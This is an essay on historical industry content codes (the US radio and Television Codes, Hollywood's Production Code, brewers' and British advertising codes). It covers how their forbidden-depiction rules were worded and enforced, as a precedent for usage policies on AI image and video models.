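# Industry codes on forbidden depictions as a precedent for AI image and video policy

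## What is an industry content code, and why do industries write them?

An industry content code is a written set of content rules that an industry body adopts for its members. American radio stations drew up their first code in 1928, the Hollywood studios followed in 1930, and British advertisers work under two codes today. A large part of any code deals with forbidden depictions, meaning things that members may not show, or may not show in a certain way. Companies that offer AI models for making images and video now publish similar rules, and since 2025 legislators have begun to replace some of those rules with law.

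### From company rule to criminal law

Content rules differ most in who runs and enforces them. Regulators coined much of the vocabulary for these differences, and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, sets it out clearly in its statement *Identifying appropriate regulatory solutions* (2008). Under self-regulation, an industry collectively runs a scheme without formal oversight, and usually no one has reserve legal powers to enforce it. Under co-regulation, the industry and a public authority run the scheme together, and the authority normally keeps "backstop" powers to step in if the industry body fails. Under statutory regulation, a legislature or regulator sets the rules and public authorities enforce them. The Australian Law Reform Commission, in *Regulatory forms*, places these on a continuum and adds quasi-regulation, which in Australian usage covers rules that a government pushes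 an industry to follow without legislating.

Industry codes fall between company rules and criminal law. A single company can make rules that bind only itself, as the NBC radio network did in the 1930s, while criminal law applies to everyone.

| Kind of rule | Who writes it | What a rule-breaker risks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company rule | One company | The company drops the programme or the customer | NBC's programme policies |
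| Self-regulation | An industry body | Bad publicity, loss of a seal or of membership | US Television Code, 1952 |
| Co-regulation | An industry body, with a public authority behind it | Referral to the authority | UK rules on broadcast advertising |
| Statutory regulation | A legislature or regulator | A fine or the loss of a licence | US limits on indecent daytime broadcasts |
| Criminal law | A legislature | Prosecution | Laws against child sexual abuse images |

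The UK's Advertising Standards Authority works at two points on this scale, with one code for posters, print and online advertising and another for television and radio. It cannot fine anyone or take an advertiser to court, though a public enforcer can take up misleading advertisements. According to an older UK government note, the authority can publish its rulings every week, ask for an advertisement to come down, ask the trade to withdraw privileges, and make persistent offenders submit their material before publication. Broadcasters, however, must follow the code under their licences, and the authority can refer one that keeps refusing to comply to Ofcom.

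A set of rules can also move along the scale with little change in wording. In 1933 President Roosevelt signed a broadcasting code under a New Deal recovery law. *Broadcast Self-Regulation* (MacCarthy 1994), a history of the American broadcasters' codes, recounts that most of the code came from standards that American stations had adopted in 1929 and then largely ignored. For about a year and a half those rules had the force of federal law, even for stations that had never signed up to them, until the Supreme Court struck down the whole system. The industry then returned to a voluntary code, which it again largely ignored.

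Ofcom thinks self-regulation tends to work where the industry as a whole wants the problem solved, and tends to fail where individual companies gain by staying out or cheating. In later evidence to a public inquiry into the press, reprinted in the House of Lords Communications Committee's *Media convergence* (2013), Ofcom added that co-regulation has the same tension between shared and individual interests, but usually less of it, because participants who fail to resolve it face a sanction. Ofcom is itself a regulator, which may incline it towards this view.

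In 1926 the US government lost its power to assign radio wavelengths, and stations began to drown each other out. The National Association of Broadcasters (NAB), a trade body founded three years earlier, asked all 536 stations to sign a certificate promising to keep to their old wavelengths and hours. Only 150 responded. In MacCarthy's reading, the industry could have drawn up a workable plan but had no way to make a station follow it when doing so might put the station out of business. Congress had to settle the matter with the Radio Act of 1927.

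### What a rule can aim at

Content rules also differ in whether they target what appears on screen, how the programme treats it, or what the audience understands from it. American broadcasters used all three kinds in *The Television Code* (1952) of the National Association of Radio and Television Broadcasters, as the NAB was then called. Stations could not show illegal drugs being administered at all. A story could include illicit sex if the programme did not treat it as "commendable". Performers could not take up positions that suggested "lewdness and impropriety", whatever they were wearing.

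These rules require very different kinds of work from reviewers. To enforce the drug rule, a reviewer looks for the needle. To judge whether a programme commends adultery, the reviewer needs the whole plot, since the same bedroom scene may pass or fail depending on whether things end well for the lovers. To apply a rule on suggestion, the reviewer has to guess how viewers will understand a scene, and viewers differ. The broadcasters knew this and forbade smut and profanity "even when likely to be understood only by part of the audience".

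Implication means leading an audience to understand something without showing it. It overlaps with circumvention, which means keeping to the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose, but not all implication is circumvention. A film-maker who fades to black at the bedroom door may be doing just what the code's writers hoped for. Advertising offers a plainer case of circumvention. The Television Code required stations to refuse advertisements for hard liquor, but a company that sold both whisky and ginger ale could have bought time for the ginger ale and shown the brand name as often as it liked. So the broadcasters added a rule that advertisers must not use copy for an acceptable product to publicise the brand of an unacceptable one.

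### A short chronology

The NAB adopted its first radio code in January 1928, with few specifics and no enforcement. A fuller version in March 1929 banned offensive and obscene matter, as well as commercials between seven and eleven in the evening. Fewer than half of American stations belonged to the NAB at the time, and members did not have to comply. In 1939 the NAB passed a more detailed code and set up a committee to enforce it, but from 1945 it described the code as a guide for individual stations. The American Historical Association's discussion pamphlet *How Far Should the Government Control Radio?* (1946) notes that some stations stayed outside the NAB and that some members did not follow every provision.

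The Hollywood studios' trade association, under Will Hays, also adopted a code for film, the Production Code, in 1930. It began to enforce the code seriously in 1934 and replaced it with age ratings in 1968. Broadcasters drew on both this code and their own radio code when they wrote one for television. The Television Code took effect on 1 March 1952, and stations in good standing could display a "Seal of Good Practice" on screen. The NAB dropped the code after settling an antitrust suit in November 1982 over its limits on advertising.

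Makers of particular products wrote codes too. American distillers kept their advertisements off radio from 1936 and off television from 1948, and ended both bans in 1996. The cigarette companies adopted an advertising code in 1964, a few months after the US Surgeon General's report on smoking and disease. In Britain, the advertising industry published its first general code in 1961 and founded the Advertising Standards Authority the following year. The authority took over the regulation of broadcast advertising in 2004, under contract to Ofcom, and its two codes are now in force.

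### Why industries write codes

Industries usually write content codes because they fear government intervention, and this was true from the start. The Federal Radio Commission, which Congress created in 1927, had more applicants than frequencies and announced that it would consider what stations broadcast when it granted licences. According to MacCarthy, the NAB wrote its 1928 code to keep the commission out of programming.

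Ten years later the pressure was more public. On 30 October 1938 CBS broadcast Orson Welles's *War of the Worlds*, a play in the form of news bulletins about a Martian landing, and some listeners thought it was real. Frank McNinch, who chaired the radio commission's successor, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), summoned the heads of the three national networks to Washington. According to the trade newsletter Heinl Report (1938), they agreed to use the words "flash" and "bulletin" with great discretion in drama, and McNinch insisted that he was not censoring anyone.

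On 12 November McNinch spoke to the country over all three networks. MacCarthy quotes the line that people remember: "If you can't police yourself, someone else will do it for you." The long extract that Summers (1939) reprinted in *Radio Censorship* is gentler. In it, McNinch calls government censorship "impracticable and definitely objectionable" and promises to fight any bill for it. He also reminds station owners that they hold valuable government licences for frequencies that belong to the whole people, and tells them that they must censor themselves "even if now and then it costs them money". The trade magazine Broadcasting (1938) reported that he closed with a list of things bound to affect radio: an investigation of the networks that was about to open, possible new regulations, possible new legislation, and a greater or lesser degree of self-regulation. Because his commission renewed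 their licences, this list was probably enough of a threat to station owners.

The investigation opened two days later. Its first witness was David Sarnoff, president of the Radio Corporation of America, which owned NBC. Sarnoff quoted McNinch's speech with approval and proposed a single code for the whole industry, with an agency to administer it. The NAB passed one the next year. The speech was not the only cause, since NBC had been developing its own programme policies for twelve years and Sarnoff may have wanted a common code anyway. But the industry's trade press openly argued that a code would be worth accepting if it confined the FCC to technical matters. MacCarthy adds that broadcasters also worried that the FCC might go after the networks' control of broadcasting as an indirect way of dealing with programmes.

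Television repeated the pattern, with Congress in the FCC's role. In the spring of 1951 Senator William Benton, a Connecticut Democrat who had made a fortune in advertising, introduced a bill for an eleven-member citizens' board that would report every year on how well broadcasters served the public. The board could only advise. Berlyn (1951), in *Freeze Lift Delay Urged by Benton Plan*, reported Benton's denial that he wanted a board of censors, and also the broadcasters' fear of constant surveillance by a semi-governmental body. In an editorial headed *Benton's Never-Never Land*, the trade magazine Broadcasting Telecasting (1951) explained why advice might be enough to worry about: the President would appoint the board and also appointed the FCC's members, so the FCC would soon be agreeing to every "suggestion". (MacCarthy has the Senate making the appointments, which would weaken the argument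 somewhat.)

The dates are consistent with broadcasters having written the code under threat, though the sequence is less neat than in the usual account. The NAB set up its television standards committee in April 1951, before Benton's bill but after he had put forward a first resolution on television that same month. Drafting began in July. In October, days before the members met in Chicago to consider the text, the same magazine's editorial *No Easy Job* (1951) urged them to act "unless telecasters wish to deliver their futures to the likes of Senator Benton". They adopted the code by the end of the year. Benton's bill had helped to produce the code even though its prospects were uncertain. Congress never passed it, and another editorial on the same page, *Where Credit Is Due*, observed that no measure harmful to broadcasters had got through that session.

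Broadcasters also had Hollywood as an example. A television executive cited the film industry's success in using self-regulation to ward off government censorship, according to the teaching site History Matters, which summarises the testimony from a Senate report.

Government could also expose broadcasters to more competition. Benton's proposals included a longer freeze on new television stations, to give educators time to claim channels, and encouragement for subscription broadcasting. In a history of the Television Code described by Boston University (2018), Deborah Jaramillo argues that the NAB developed it to protect commercial television from those rivals. On this reading, giving up some objectionable content was a small concession that helped broadcasters keep their business model. The argument is compatible with fear of censorship as a motive, and it helps to explain why an industry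 would adopt rules in response to a board that had no power to compel it.

Broadcasters also hoped their codes would bring good publicity, but this didn't always work. The American Civil Liberties Union praised the 1939 radio code, then attacked the Television Code as illegal censorship and asked the FCC to look into it. Fear of government also does not always outweigh the desire for money. The NAB left cigarette commercials largely alone through the 1960s, until Congress banned them.

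### Image and video models

An image or video model is a program that a company has trained on a very large number of pictures or clips, most of them paired with descriptions. The user types a prompt, sometimes adding a photograph to alter, and the model computes a new image or video to match, called the output. The provider is the company that makes the model available. Most providers run their models on their own computers, so they can refuse a prompt or check the output with a filter before the user receives it. Others release an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, run and modify beyond the provider's control. Either way, the provider usually publishes a usage policy, a company rule that binds only its own users. In writing this policy, the provider faces the same problem the broadcasters did. It has to describe forbidden pictures before anyone has made them, and decide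 whether to ban a subject outright, ban certain treatments of it, or also ban images that clearly imply it without showing anything explicit. The provider also has to put these decisions into a form that software can apply to millions of requests from strangers, whereas a network's reviewers could read a script and telephone the producer.

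## How did the codes say what could not be shown?

American broadcasters issued fourteen editions of their Television Code in under eighteen years. The fourteenth, which the National Association of Broadcasters published in September 1969, has 34 numbered rules on general programme content and a longer set for advertising. Together, these rules include every form of prohibition that Hollywood, the brewers and the British advertising industry have used. The form of a prohibition determines how much a producer can know before shooting starts and what a reviewer has to look at afterwards.

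### Banning a thing

The simplest rule names an object or an act and forbids showing it. In 1969 the broadcasters still allowed no advertising for hard liquor, and they allowed no hypnosis on the air. American brewers wrote an even plainer example. The Beer Institute's *Advertising and Marketing Code* (2015), which the brewers' trade body maintains for its members, contains the sentence "Beer advertising and marketing materials should not depict Santa Claus." An advertiser knows what to leave out before anyone has drawn a sketch, and a reviewer can decide from a single frame. (The institute's counsel, Saunders (2026), in *The Ad Code*, describes the current version more loosely. Brewers should "consider carefully" whether to use Santa, which, if the summary is accurate, turns the ban into advice.)

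Babor, Xuan and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the US Beer Institute's Self-Regulation Code*, tested the brewers' code clause by clause. They collected the 289 beer commercials that ran nationally during American college basketball tournaments from 1999 to 2008, set aside 41 that appeared to comply, and had fifteen public health professionals rate the rest against the 1997 version of the code. No commercial showed Santa Claus, but this is limited evidence that the rule against showing him was clear, since the tournaments take place in March and April, when few brewers would have reason to use him.

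The 1997 code also had a flat ban on depicting "the act of drinking", and a majority of the raters saw a breach of it in 53% of the commercials. Read literally, the ban covered only sipping and swallowing, which the commercials rarely showed. But they often showed people holding open bottles in settings that implied they were drinking, and many raters counted that. When the researchers averaged the raters' scores instead of using the majority's judgment, the figure fell to 27%. A flat ban is therefore predictable only if people agree on what counts as the thing it names. Santa Claus is easy to identify, but drinking starts somewhere between opening the bottle and swallowing. The brewers dropped the rule in 2006. The broadcasters had made a similar rule for beer and wine commercials in 1965, and advertisers learned to sell beer without showing anyone drink it.

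Flat bans also prohibit harmless things, because they apply regardless of why something is on screen. The Motion Picture Producers and Distributors of America's *Motion Picture Production Code of 1930* forbade any exposure of children's sex organs, a rule that on paper covered even a baby in a bath. The studios did not add an exception for infants until December 1956, according to *The Production Code of the Motion Picture Industry (1930-1967)*, a website that collates the code's successive versions.

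The studios had more trouble writing a rule about drugs. In 1930 they ruled that films must never present the illegal drug traffic, explaining that audiences should not even hear that the trade existed. In 1946 they allowed the subject if a film neither stirred curiosity nor showed drug use in detail. They restored the flat ban in 1951, then replaced it in 1956 with six conditions, including that a film must not suggest that the habit was easy to break. The studios probably kept revisiting the rule because the flat ban excluded films that warned against drugs as well as films that glamorised them.

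Even a list of forbidden words, which is also a flat ban, can require judgement. The list that Hollywood adopted in 1939 included "nuts (except when meaning crazy)" and "alley cat (applied to a woman)", so the reviewer had to know what the speaker meant.

### Banning approval

Most of the broadcasters' rules on crime and vice allowed a programme to show such conduct as long as the portrayal was not favourable. Producers had to present crime as "undesirable and unsympathetic" and drug addiction as a vicious habit. They could not present suicide as an acceptable solution to problems, or treat divorce casually as the answer to marital problems.

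The reasons attached to Hollywood's 1930 code explained such rules by dividing sins into those that repel people, such as murder and cruelty, and those that attract them, such as illicit sex and daring robbery. Repellent sins needed less care because audiences would condemn them unprompted. Attractive sins had to be treated in a way that led audiences to condemn them.

A writer can usually see how to comply with a rule of this kind, since the thief can always get caught. The reviewer has a harder job than with a flat ban and needs the whole script, as with the 1952 rule on illicit sex. Hollywood's drafters also foresaw that a film could show ninety minutes of enjoyable sin followed by five of punishment, so they ruled that evil must never look so attractive that audiences forget the later condemnation. To apply that rule, the reviewer has to judge how attractive the film makes evil look.

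The more serious fault is that a ban on showing approval bans an opinion. The studios forbade films to create sympathy for breaking the law, "natural or human". As worded, that rule meant a film could not side with someone who defied a segregation law. The studios also told producers not to present the country's courts as unjust, though a film could show a single bad court. The broadcasters' version was milder, but it still required producers to uphold law enforcement and to portray police officers with respect unless the plot made that impossible.

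These rules also don't address how a scene might affect viewers, so the codes needed separate rules for that. A film can disapprove of a burglary from start to finish and still teach viewers how to commit one.

### Banning an effect

The broadcasters told producers to avoid presenting the techniques of crime "in such detail as to invite imitation". Hollywood's rule on the same subject included a list of crimes whose methods films should not go into: theft, robbery, safe-cracking, and the dynamiting of trains, mines and buildings. A writer could see from the list that a safe-cracking scene had to stay vague, but under the broadcasters' rule had to guess whether anyone would copy it. However, the broadcasters' rule allowed an elaborate heist that could never work in real life, and it covered crimes that nobody thought of in 1930, such as hijacking an airliner.

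Their smoking rule shows how broadly or narrowly a rule of this form can be read. Programmes were not to show cigarettes in a way that would impress young people "as a desirable habit worthy of imitation". This could rule out cigarettes for every character a teenager might admire, or it could rule out only explicit advocacy of smoking. The same edition applied almost the same words to cigarette commercials, which exist to make smoking look desirable, while planning to phase those commercials out by September 1973.

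A rule about effects must also specify whose reaction counts. Hollywood's drafters worried about the immature, the young and "the criminal classes". The current Beer Institute *Advertising & Marketing Code* uses the viewpoint of the "reasonable adult consumer of legal drinking age". The choice of viewer can matter more than the rest of the clause. If the most impressionable person in the cinema sets the standard, almost any love scene is a risk. A reasonable-adult standard lets an advertiser predict the outcome fairly well, but it may allow things that work on teenagers.

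The codes also differ in whether they compare a depiction's appeal to young people with its appeal to adults. In the 2015 text the brewers ruled out material that appeals "primarily" to people under 21, which they defined as having a special attraction for that group beyond its appeal to adults. British television rules forbid alcohol advertisements likely to appeal "strongly" to people under 18, however much they appeal to adults. A cartoon that teenagers and adults enjoy equally therefore passes the American test but could fail the British one.

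The broadcasters were strictest about language. As in 1952, they still banned smut and vulgarity even if only "part of the audience" would understand it. They took this wording from the obscenity clause in Hollywood's 1930 code, which Film Daily (1945) was still printing unchanged. Without it, a comedian could defend a vulgar joke by saying that half the audience had not understood it. But the phrase makes the rule very hard to apply. Reviewers can only cut jokes they understand, so they would need to know the slang of every group in the country, and writers can break the rule by accident. The broadcasters more or less admitted this when they added that acceptable words sometimes acquire undesirable meanings and that stations should watch for them.

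Producers who worked under rules like these relied on rulings as well as on the text. Filmindia (1940) reported that the office that administered Hollywood's code wrote 26,808 opinions interpreting it from 1934 to 1938, or about fifteen a day. Evidently many producers asked the office what the code meant.

### One dance under three rules

Suppose that a producer is shooting a nightclub scene for a crime drama. A dancer performs in a short, close-fitting costume with flesh-coloured panels.

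Hollywood's code banned all complete nudity, "in fact or in silhouette". A scene with a clothed dancer would pass this rule, and a reviewer could have cleared it from a photograph of the costume before the set was built. The drafters remarked that transparent fabrics and silhouettes are often more suggestive than bare skin, so they added silhouettes to the ban. This also banned innocent images, such as a bather's shadow behind a bathroom screen.

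The broadcasters' rules on movement and camera angles concern treatment. Dancers had to keep their movements within "the bounds of decency", and camera operators had to avoid views that dwelt on the performer's anatomy "indecently". Under these rules the costume hardly matters, and the same routine may pass when filmed from the back of the room but fail when filmed from the floor in front of the stage. The reviewer has to see the footage, because a script or a costume photograph won't show how the scene was performed and filmed. If the angle is the problem, the producer can fix the scene cheaply by cutting to another one. Hollywood had tried to make "decency" easier to check by condemning, among other things, "excessive body movements while the feet are stationary". A reviewer can see such movements, but they also occur in many respectable dances, from Hawaii to Egypt.

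Under the broadcasters' costume rule, performers were to avoid exposure that "would embarrass or offend home viewers". That depends on who is watching, so it can't be judged from the costume or the camera shot alone. A dance that doesn't bother people watching a late variety show may mortify a family with grandparents in the room. The producer finds out from letters after the broadcast. Before that, a reviewer can only guess, probably from personal taste.

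| Version of the scene | Ban on nudity | Rules on movement and camera | Rule against embarrassing viewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costumed dancer, camera at the back of the room | Passes | Passes, if the dance itself is decent | Probably passes |
| Same dance, low close-ups | Passes | Fails | Probably fails |
| Dancer behind a lit screen, apparently naked, barely moving | Fails | Could pass | Depends on who is watching |

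The ban on nudity is the least ambiguous rule, but it allows the version that most viewers would find crudest. The broadcasters applied their costume, movement and camera rules together, presumably so that each would cover what the others allowed. A producer could therefore comply with one rule and still break another.

### Exceptions for plot and context

A drafter can soften a ban by allowing the depiction when the story needs it. The broadcasters wrote that programmes should not show people drinking liquor "in American life" when "not required by the plot or for proper characterization". They had copied this almost word for word from Hollywood's code of 1930. Prohibition then made it illegal to sell alcohol in the United States, which probably explains the words "in American life". The broadcasters were still using them 36 years after Prohibition ended.

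A plot exception is weak because the producer writes the plot. To get a drinking scene past the reviewer, the writer can make the hero an alcoholic or set the story in a bar. The reviewer then has to argue that the story would work as well with a different hero or setting, which is a judgement about screenwriting. Hollywood's drafters saw this danger with nudity, the subject they cared about most, and ruled that no plot could make it necessary.

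However, some exceptions are hard to do without. The broadcasters banned racial and religious slurs but let a drama use them for a specific purpose "such as combating prejudice". A flat ban would have made it difficult to portray a bigot's speech realistically. They also put a general exception near the front of the 1969 edition, so that no rule, including those on children, would prevent serious programmes with adult themes, provided that the producers acted in good faith and did not aim to shock or exploit. A reviewer who relies on this exception has to judge motives, which are harder to identify than objects on screen.

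American and British advertising rules treat humour differently. The Beer Institute's 2015 code forbids showing illegal activity around drinking, unless the activity is a basic element of a parody or spoof that viewers can readily recognise as one. British guidance on appeal to under-18s bars advertisers from using humour to get round the rule. The American exception allows a lot of harmless slapstick, but it also gives advertisers a good reason to present any doubtful idea as a joke.

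### Who appears, and when

Rules about people can be the easiest to check. American brewers may use only models and actors who are at least 25, four years above the legal drinking age, and must back this up with "proper identification". A reviewer can check this from a document without looking at the advertisement. Nobody can run the same check on a person invented by an image model. The British rules also use 25, seven years above the legal age for buying alcohol there.

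Proof of an actor's age doesn't settle everything, because viewers can only judge by appearance. Both codes therefore add a rule about how old people look. British advertisers may not give a significant role to anyone who "is, or seems to be" under 25, with an exception for families socialising responsibly, where children may appear in the background. People seem to agree fairly well about how old someone looks, even though it is a matter of opinion. In the basketball study, where the 1997 code required actors to look over 21, between 3% and 5% of commercials were in breach under all three scoring methods.

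An age rule does not exclude famous adults whom teenagers idolize. The brewers exempt well-known athletes and entertainers from the minimum age of 25 if they are over 21, look it, and do not appeal primarily to underage people. British advertisers get a separate warning about pop stars, sporting heroes and television personalities. The American broadcasters restricted roles instead. They barred doctors, dentists and nurses, and actors playing them, from commercials for health products, because a white coat persuades viewers whether or not its wearer has medical training.

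A rule about time moves a depiction to another hour instead of forbidding it. In the eighteenth edition of the Television Code (1975), the National Association of Broadcasters kept entertainment that was unsuitable for "a general family audience" out of the first hour of network prime time and the hour before it. The hour is easy to check, but someone still has to decide what is unsuitable, so this is still an effect rule. Mistakes do less harm under such a rule, because a programme wrongly judged unsuitable goes out at nine instead of not at all. But some children are still awake at nine, as the broadcasters acknowledged in the same edition.

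Time rules also cover only what their drafters list. In Japan the drinks industry keeps alcohol advertisements off television during certain hours. *Patterns of alcohol and alcohol-flavoured non-alcoholic beverage advertisements over Japanese free-to-air television networks* found complete compliance, but almost 30% of advertisements for alcohol-flavoured non-alcoholic drinks aired during those hours. The industry's standards required members to treat such drinks as alcohol but did not specify advertising hours for them. The Beer Institute (2026) addressed a similar gap this January by extending its code to non-alcoholic products. In Britain, where broadcasters keep adult material until after 9 pm, *A content analysis of alcohol content in UK television* found images of alcohol in more than half of peak-time programmes, about as often before nine as after. Most brand appearances were in programmes,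 which the rules for commercials do not cover.

American brewers restrict their advertising by the make-up of the audience instead of the time of day. According to Saunders, they now advertise only where at least 73.8% of the audience is of legal drinking age, a figure derived from the 2020 census. This threshold is precise, and buyers of advertising time can check it in advance and audit it later. It is also lenient, because an audience about as young as the country as a whole meets it. A broadcast with twenty million viewers could therefore show beer commercials to about five million people under 21.

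### Banning a hint

The Advertising Standards Authority administers the British rules on broadcast alcohol advertising. The word "imply" appears in nine of the eighteen rules in the code's *Alcohol* section. Advertisers must not imply that alcohol can contribute to popularity or confidence, that it can overcome problems, or that the success of a social occasion depends on it. The section opens with a warning that the spirit of the rules applies as well as the letter.

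The American brewers' nearest equivalent is much narrower. It bars them from claiming or representing that people "cannot obtain" social, professional, athletic or other success without beer, which hardly any advertiser would want to say. A commercial in which a dull party comes to life when someone arrives with a crate of beer would pass the American rule, because it doesn't claim that the guests could not have enjoyed themselves otherwise. It would fail the British one, since the official guidance specifically rules out showing alcohol transform an occasion. *Beer Ads Up to Code, Self-Regulatory Body Concludes*, by the law firm Manatt, describes a complaint under the American clause about two Modelo commercials, one of which ended with an injured Iraq War veteran raising a beer with a medal around her neck. The brewers' review board found both within the code. This seems right on the wording,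 although the veteran's commercial plainly shows beer alongside achievement.

Raters disagreed even about the narrow clause. In the basketball study, the rule on success and problem-solving had a breach rate of 39% when a majority of raters was enough to count a breach, and 15% when the researchers averaged scores. Many raters probably marked any commercial that linked beer with success. They may have expected the code to forbid that, but the brewers' rule was narrower.

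Lloyd, Cameron and colleagues (2020), in *Do marketing and alcohol treatment/public health experts think televised alcohol advertisements abide...*, ran a similar test on the British rules. They showed seven television commercials to 25 marketing experts and 25 experts in alcohol treatment or public health, most of them university staff. The experts saw a breach of the rule against implying that alcohol changes mood, behaviour or physical condition in 57% of their assessments, of the rule on popularity and confidence in 55%, and of the rule against linking alcohol with illegal drugs in 1%. As with Santa Claus, the low number partly reflects what advertisers don't want to show. The high numbers depend on the raters, and the health experts reported more breaches than the marketing experts did. But the rules the experts most often saw breached were also the ones most often seen as breached by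 373 members of the public in an earlier study, with a correlation of 0.98 between the two rankings.

The experts worked from the language of the rules. Advertisers have more to go on, because Clearcast, which checks British television advertisements before broadcast, prints official guidance under each rule in *NOG 19. Alcohol*. Much of the guidance pairs an example of what is acceptable with an example of what is not. A character may buy drinks for a group of friends, but nothing may suggest that the friends will take turns buying, and the word "round" is unacceptable. A champagne cork may pop and spill some wine, but guests may not get soaked. A couple may exchange affectionate kisses, but without any hint of a sexual motive. Enough of these examples turn a ban on hinting at something into a set of specific bans that an advertiser can follow.

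Examples cannot settle every case. Under the guidance, when an advertisement shows someone driving, advertisers should remove "any ambiguity" about whether the driver has been drinking or will drink. They therefore have to think of the worst story viewers could read into the scene and rule it out. A man who leaves a bar with his car keys in his hand could be a problem even if he drank only orange juice. A ban on implying catches evasions that every other form lets through, but its main drawback is that it also catches many scenes whose makers meant to imply nothing.

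### Old prejudices, clearly drafted

From March 1930 until December 1956, Hollywood's code included the sentence "Miscegenation (sex relationships between the white and black races) is forbidden." The drafting is hard to fault. The studios named what they banned, defined it in brackets and allowed no exceptions, so a reviewer could have applied the rule from a cast list and a synopsis. The rule was also racist, and its clarity made it more effective. The studios attached pages of reasons to their code, but the passage on sex discusses marriage, passion and "impure love" without mentioning race, perhaps because the drafters thought nobody needed persuading.

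The studios also forbade "sex perversion or any inference to it", a phrase that covered homosexuality, so a film could not hint that gay people existed. The ban lasted until October 1961, when the studios decided that films could deal with "sex aberrations" with restraint and care. In 1969, the television broadcasters still listed "abnormalities" next to sex crimes as generally unacceptable.

In 1939 the studios told producers to leave out a list of insults for Chinese, Italian, Black, Jewish and other people. They explained that the words offended cinema-goers, "more particularly" those in foreign countries, which suggests they cared about ticket sales abroad at least as much as about anyone's dignity at home. For the next seventeen years, the code advised against insulting Black people but also prohibited showing a Black person in love with a white person. In December 1956 the studios dropped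 the miscegenation clause, and in the same revision they banned films that tend to incite "bigotry or hatred" between races.

An industry code based on audience objections also records which people the audience objects to seeing. A flat ban keeps that judgement in force until someone amends the text, which took 26 years for the ban on interracial couples. Vaguer language would not necessarily have been kinder, because reviewers could still have kept these couples off the screen under a rule about good taste. The explicit clause at least stated the prejudice openly and gave critics a specific sentence to demand that the studios remove.

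The broadcasters chose vaguer wording in 1975. They noted in the new preamble that their audience was pluralistic, and they replaced the three rules on costume, dancers' movements and camera angles with one sentence requiring producers to handle costume and movement with "sensitivity". Sex, race, age, religion and nationality required "special sensitivity". They dropped the reference to abnormalities. The new rule told a producer almost nothing about how to shoot a nightclub scene, and the producer would have had to ask the network.

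## How was compliance checked, and how often were the codes broken?

From 1934, the film industry's trade association would not let members release a film without its approval. Television producers under the 1975 code had to ask the network what they could show. Most other industries checked for breaches after release, either through their own reviews or by waiting for complaints. How well these systems worked depended more on whether anyone could keep an offender from reaching an audience than on how carefully reviewers looked.

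### Review before release

From July 1934 the studios' trade association ran a review office, the Production Code Administration, under a former journalist named Joseph Breen. A studio normally sent the office a script before shooting began. Breen's staff wrote back listing the lines, costumes and scenes they expected to reject, and the studio revised the script. This exchange could repeat several times. The staff later watched the finished film and, if it satisfied them, issued a numbered certificate known as the seal. A producer who disagreed with the office could appeal to the association's board in New York.

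Script review was cheap for everyone, because a studio could cross out a line for free but had to pay a cast and crew to reshoot it. By the time the staff saw the finished film, the studio had spent its money, so the office was probably reluctant to demand more than cuts.

British television advertisements go through the same two stages today. An advertising agency sends a script to Clearcast, whose staff compare it with the broadcast code, ask for evidence behind factual claims and suggest changes. They then watch the finished commercial and can approve it for certain hours only. Broadcasters insist on clearance because their licences make them responsible for the advertisements they show. The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) can still rule against a cleared commercial after viewers complain.

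British advertisers can ask for advice on their print and online advertisements, but they don't have to. The Committees of Advertising Practice (CAP), which write the codes that the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) applies, run the advice service. According to ASA and CAP's *Annual Report 2025*, the service answered 4,343 individual queries that year, and the ASA's software scanned nearly 60 million online advertisements.

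When a reviewer stops a scene before release, no breach occurs and few people outside the office hear about it. Outsiders can therefore count only the breaches that reviewers missed or thought acceptable.

American television had reviewers too, but each network employed its own. In 1969 Senator John Pastore suggested that the networks let the code office of the NAB, the broadcasters' trade body, clear their entertainment programmes. In return, MacCarthy recounts, Pastore offered to work with the industry on a law to make licence renewals easier. NBC and ABC agreed, but CBS refused because it did not want a "single final arbiter" of what the networks broadcast.

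CBS had a good argument, whatever its motives. A producer turned down by one network can try another, so an overcautious reviewer keeps a programme off only one channel. Film producers had no such second chance with the big studios, which all used Breen's office. The case for a single reviewer is that it stops networks from competing for viewers by being a little laxer than their rivals, and gives producers the same answer everywhere. But Pastore's offer would also have given a senator some influence over the one office that reviewed every programme.

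### Checks after broadcast

Under radio's 1929 code, the NAB's directors would investigate written accusations against a station and tell the station what they had found, but the code provided for no further action.

The Television Code of 1952 added a penalty. A station could lose its right to display the Seal of Good Practice for "continuing, willful or gross" violations, though not for a single careless lapse. A Review Board collected complaints and could propose the withdrawal, but two-thirds of the NAB's television directors, who came from the same industry as the station they were judging, had to agree.

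In 1962 the NAB gave the daily work to a new Code Authority for radio and television, and the Review Board turned to hearing appeals. The Code Authority periodically checked subscribing stations' broadcasts and took up complaints, including those from competitors. A competitor is a useful informant because it watches its rivals closely and loses money when one of them airs more commercials than the code allows, but it has much less reason to report something that every station profits from.

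A station that lost the code's seal kept its licence and could go on broadcasting. But the federal court that ruled on the government's antitrust case against the code in 1982 took the threat of suspension seriously, because a suspended station stood to lose advertising. If the court was right, the penalty worked through advertisers and hardly at all through viewers, few of whom probably chose a channel by its seal.

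### Complaints and automated scanning

In 2025, the ASA resolved more than 40,000 complaints about 25,397 advertisements. Nearly all the complaints came from the public. Complaints cost little to collect and show a regulator what bothers people, but they are a poor guide to how often advertisers break the rules, because someone has to see the advertisement, dislike it, know where to complain and take the trouble to do it. An online advertisement aimed at people who enjoy a certain kind of joke may never reach anyone who would object to it.

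Complaints also take a long time to decide. Noel, Babor and Robaina (2017), in *Industry Self-regulation of alcohol marketing*, point out that a campaign may be over before anyone rules on it, so an order to withdraw the advertisement does the advertiser no harm. According to Brews News' *ABAC 2025 Annual Report Released*, the panel that applies Australia's alcohol code took an average of 19.5 business days to decide a complaint in 2025, which is quick for a tribunal but slow when the advertisement is a social media post.

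The ASA has therefore moved much of its effort to finding breaches itself. This work took up 5% of its regulatory resources in 2012 and 45% by the end of 2025, while the share spent on complaints fell from 67% to 38%. Its Active Ad Monitoring system captures online advertisements in bulk and screens them with AI. Staff review the ads it flags, act on those they judge to be in breach, and feed their findings back into the system. The Media Leader's *ASA’s AI monitoring system processed twice as many ads last year* attributes 68 formal rulings in 2025 to the system, or 23% of all published ASA rulings.

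The ASA also got advertisers to amend or remove 22,383 advertisements in 2025. The ASA's *2025 objectives and KPIs* shows that all but 399 of these were for prescription-only medicines, which companies may not advertise to the British public at all. Software is well suited to checking for breaches of a flat ban like this. The total fell by 34% from the year before, and the part that did not concern medicines fell by 84%. These totals can't serve as a breach rate, because a fall may mean that advertisers behaved better or that the ASA spent its time on something else.

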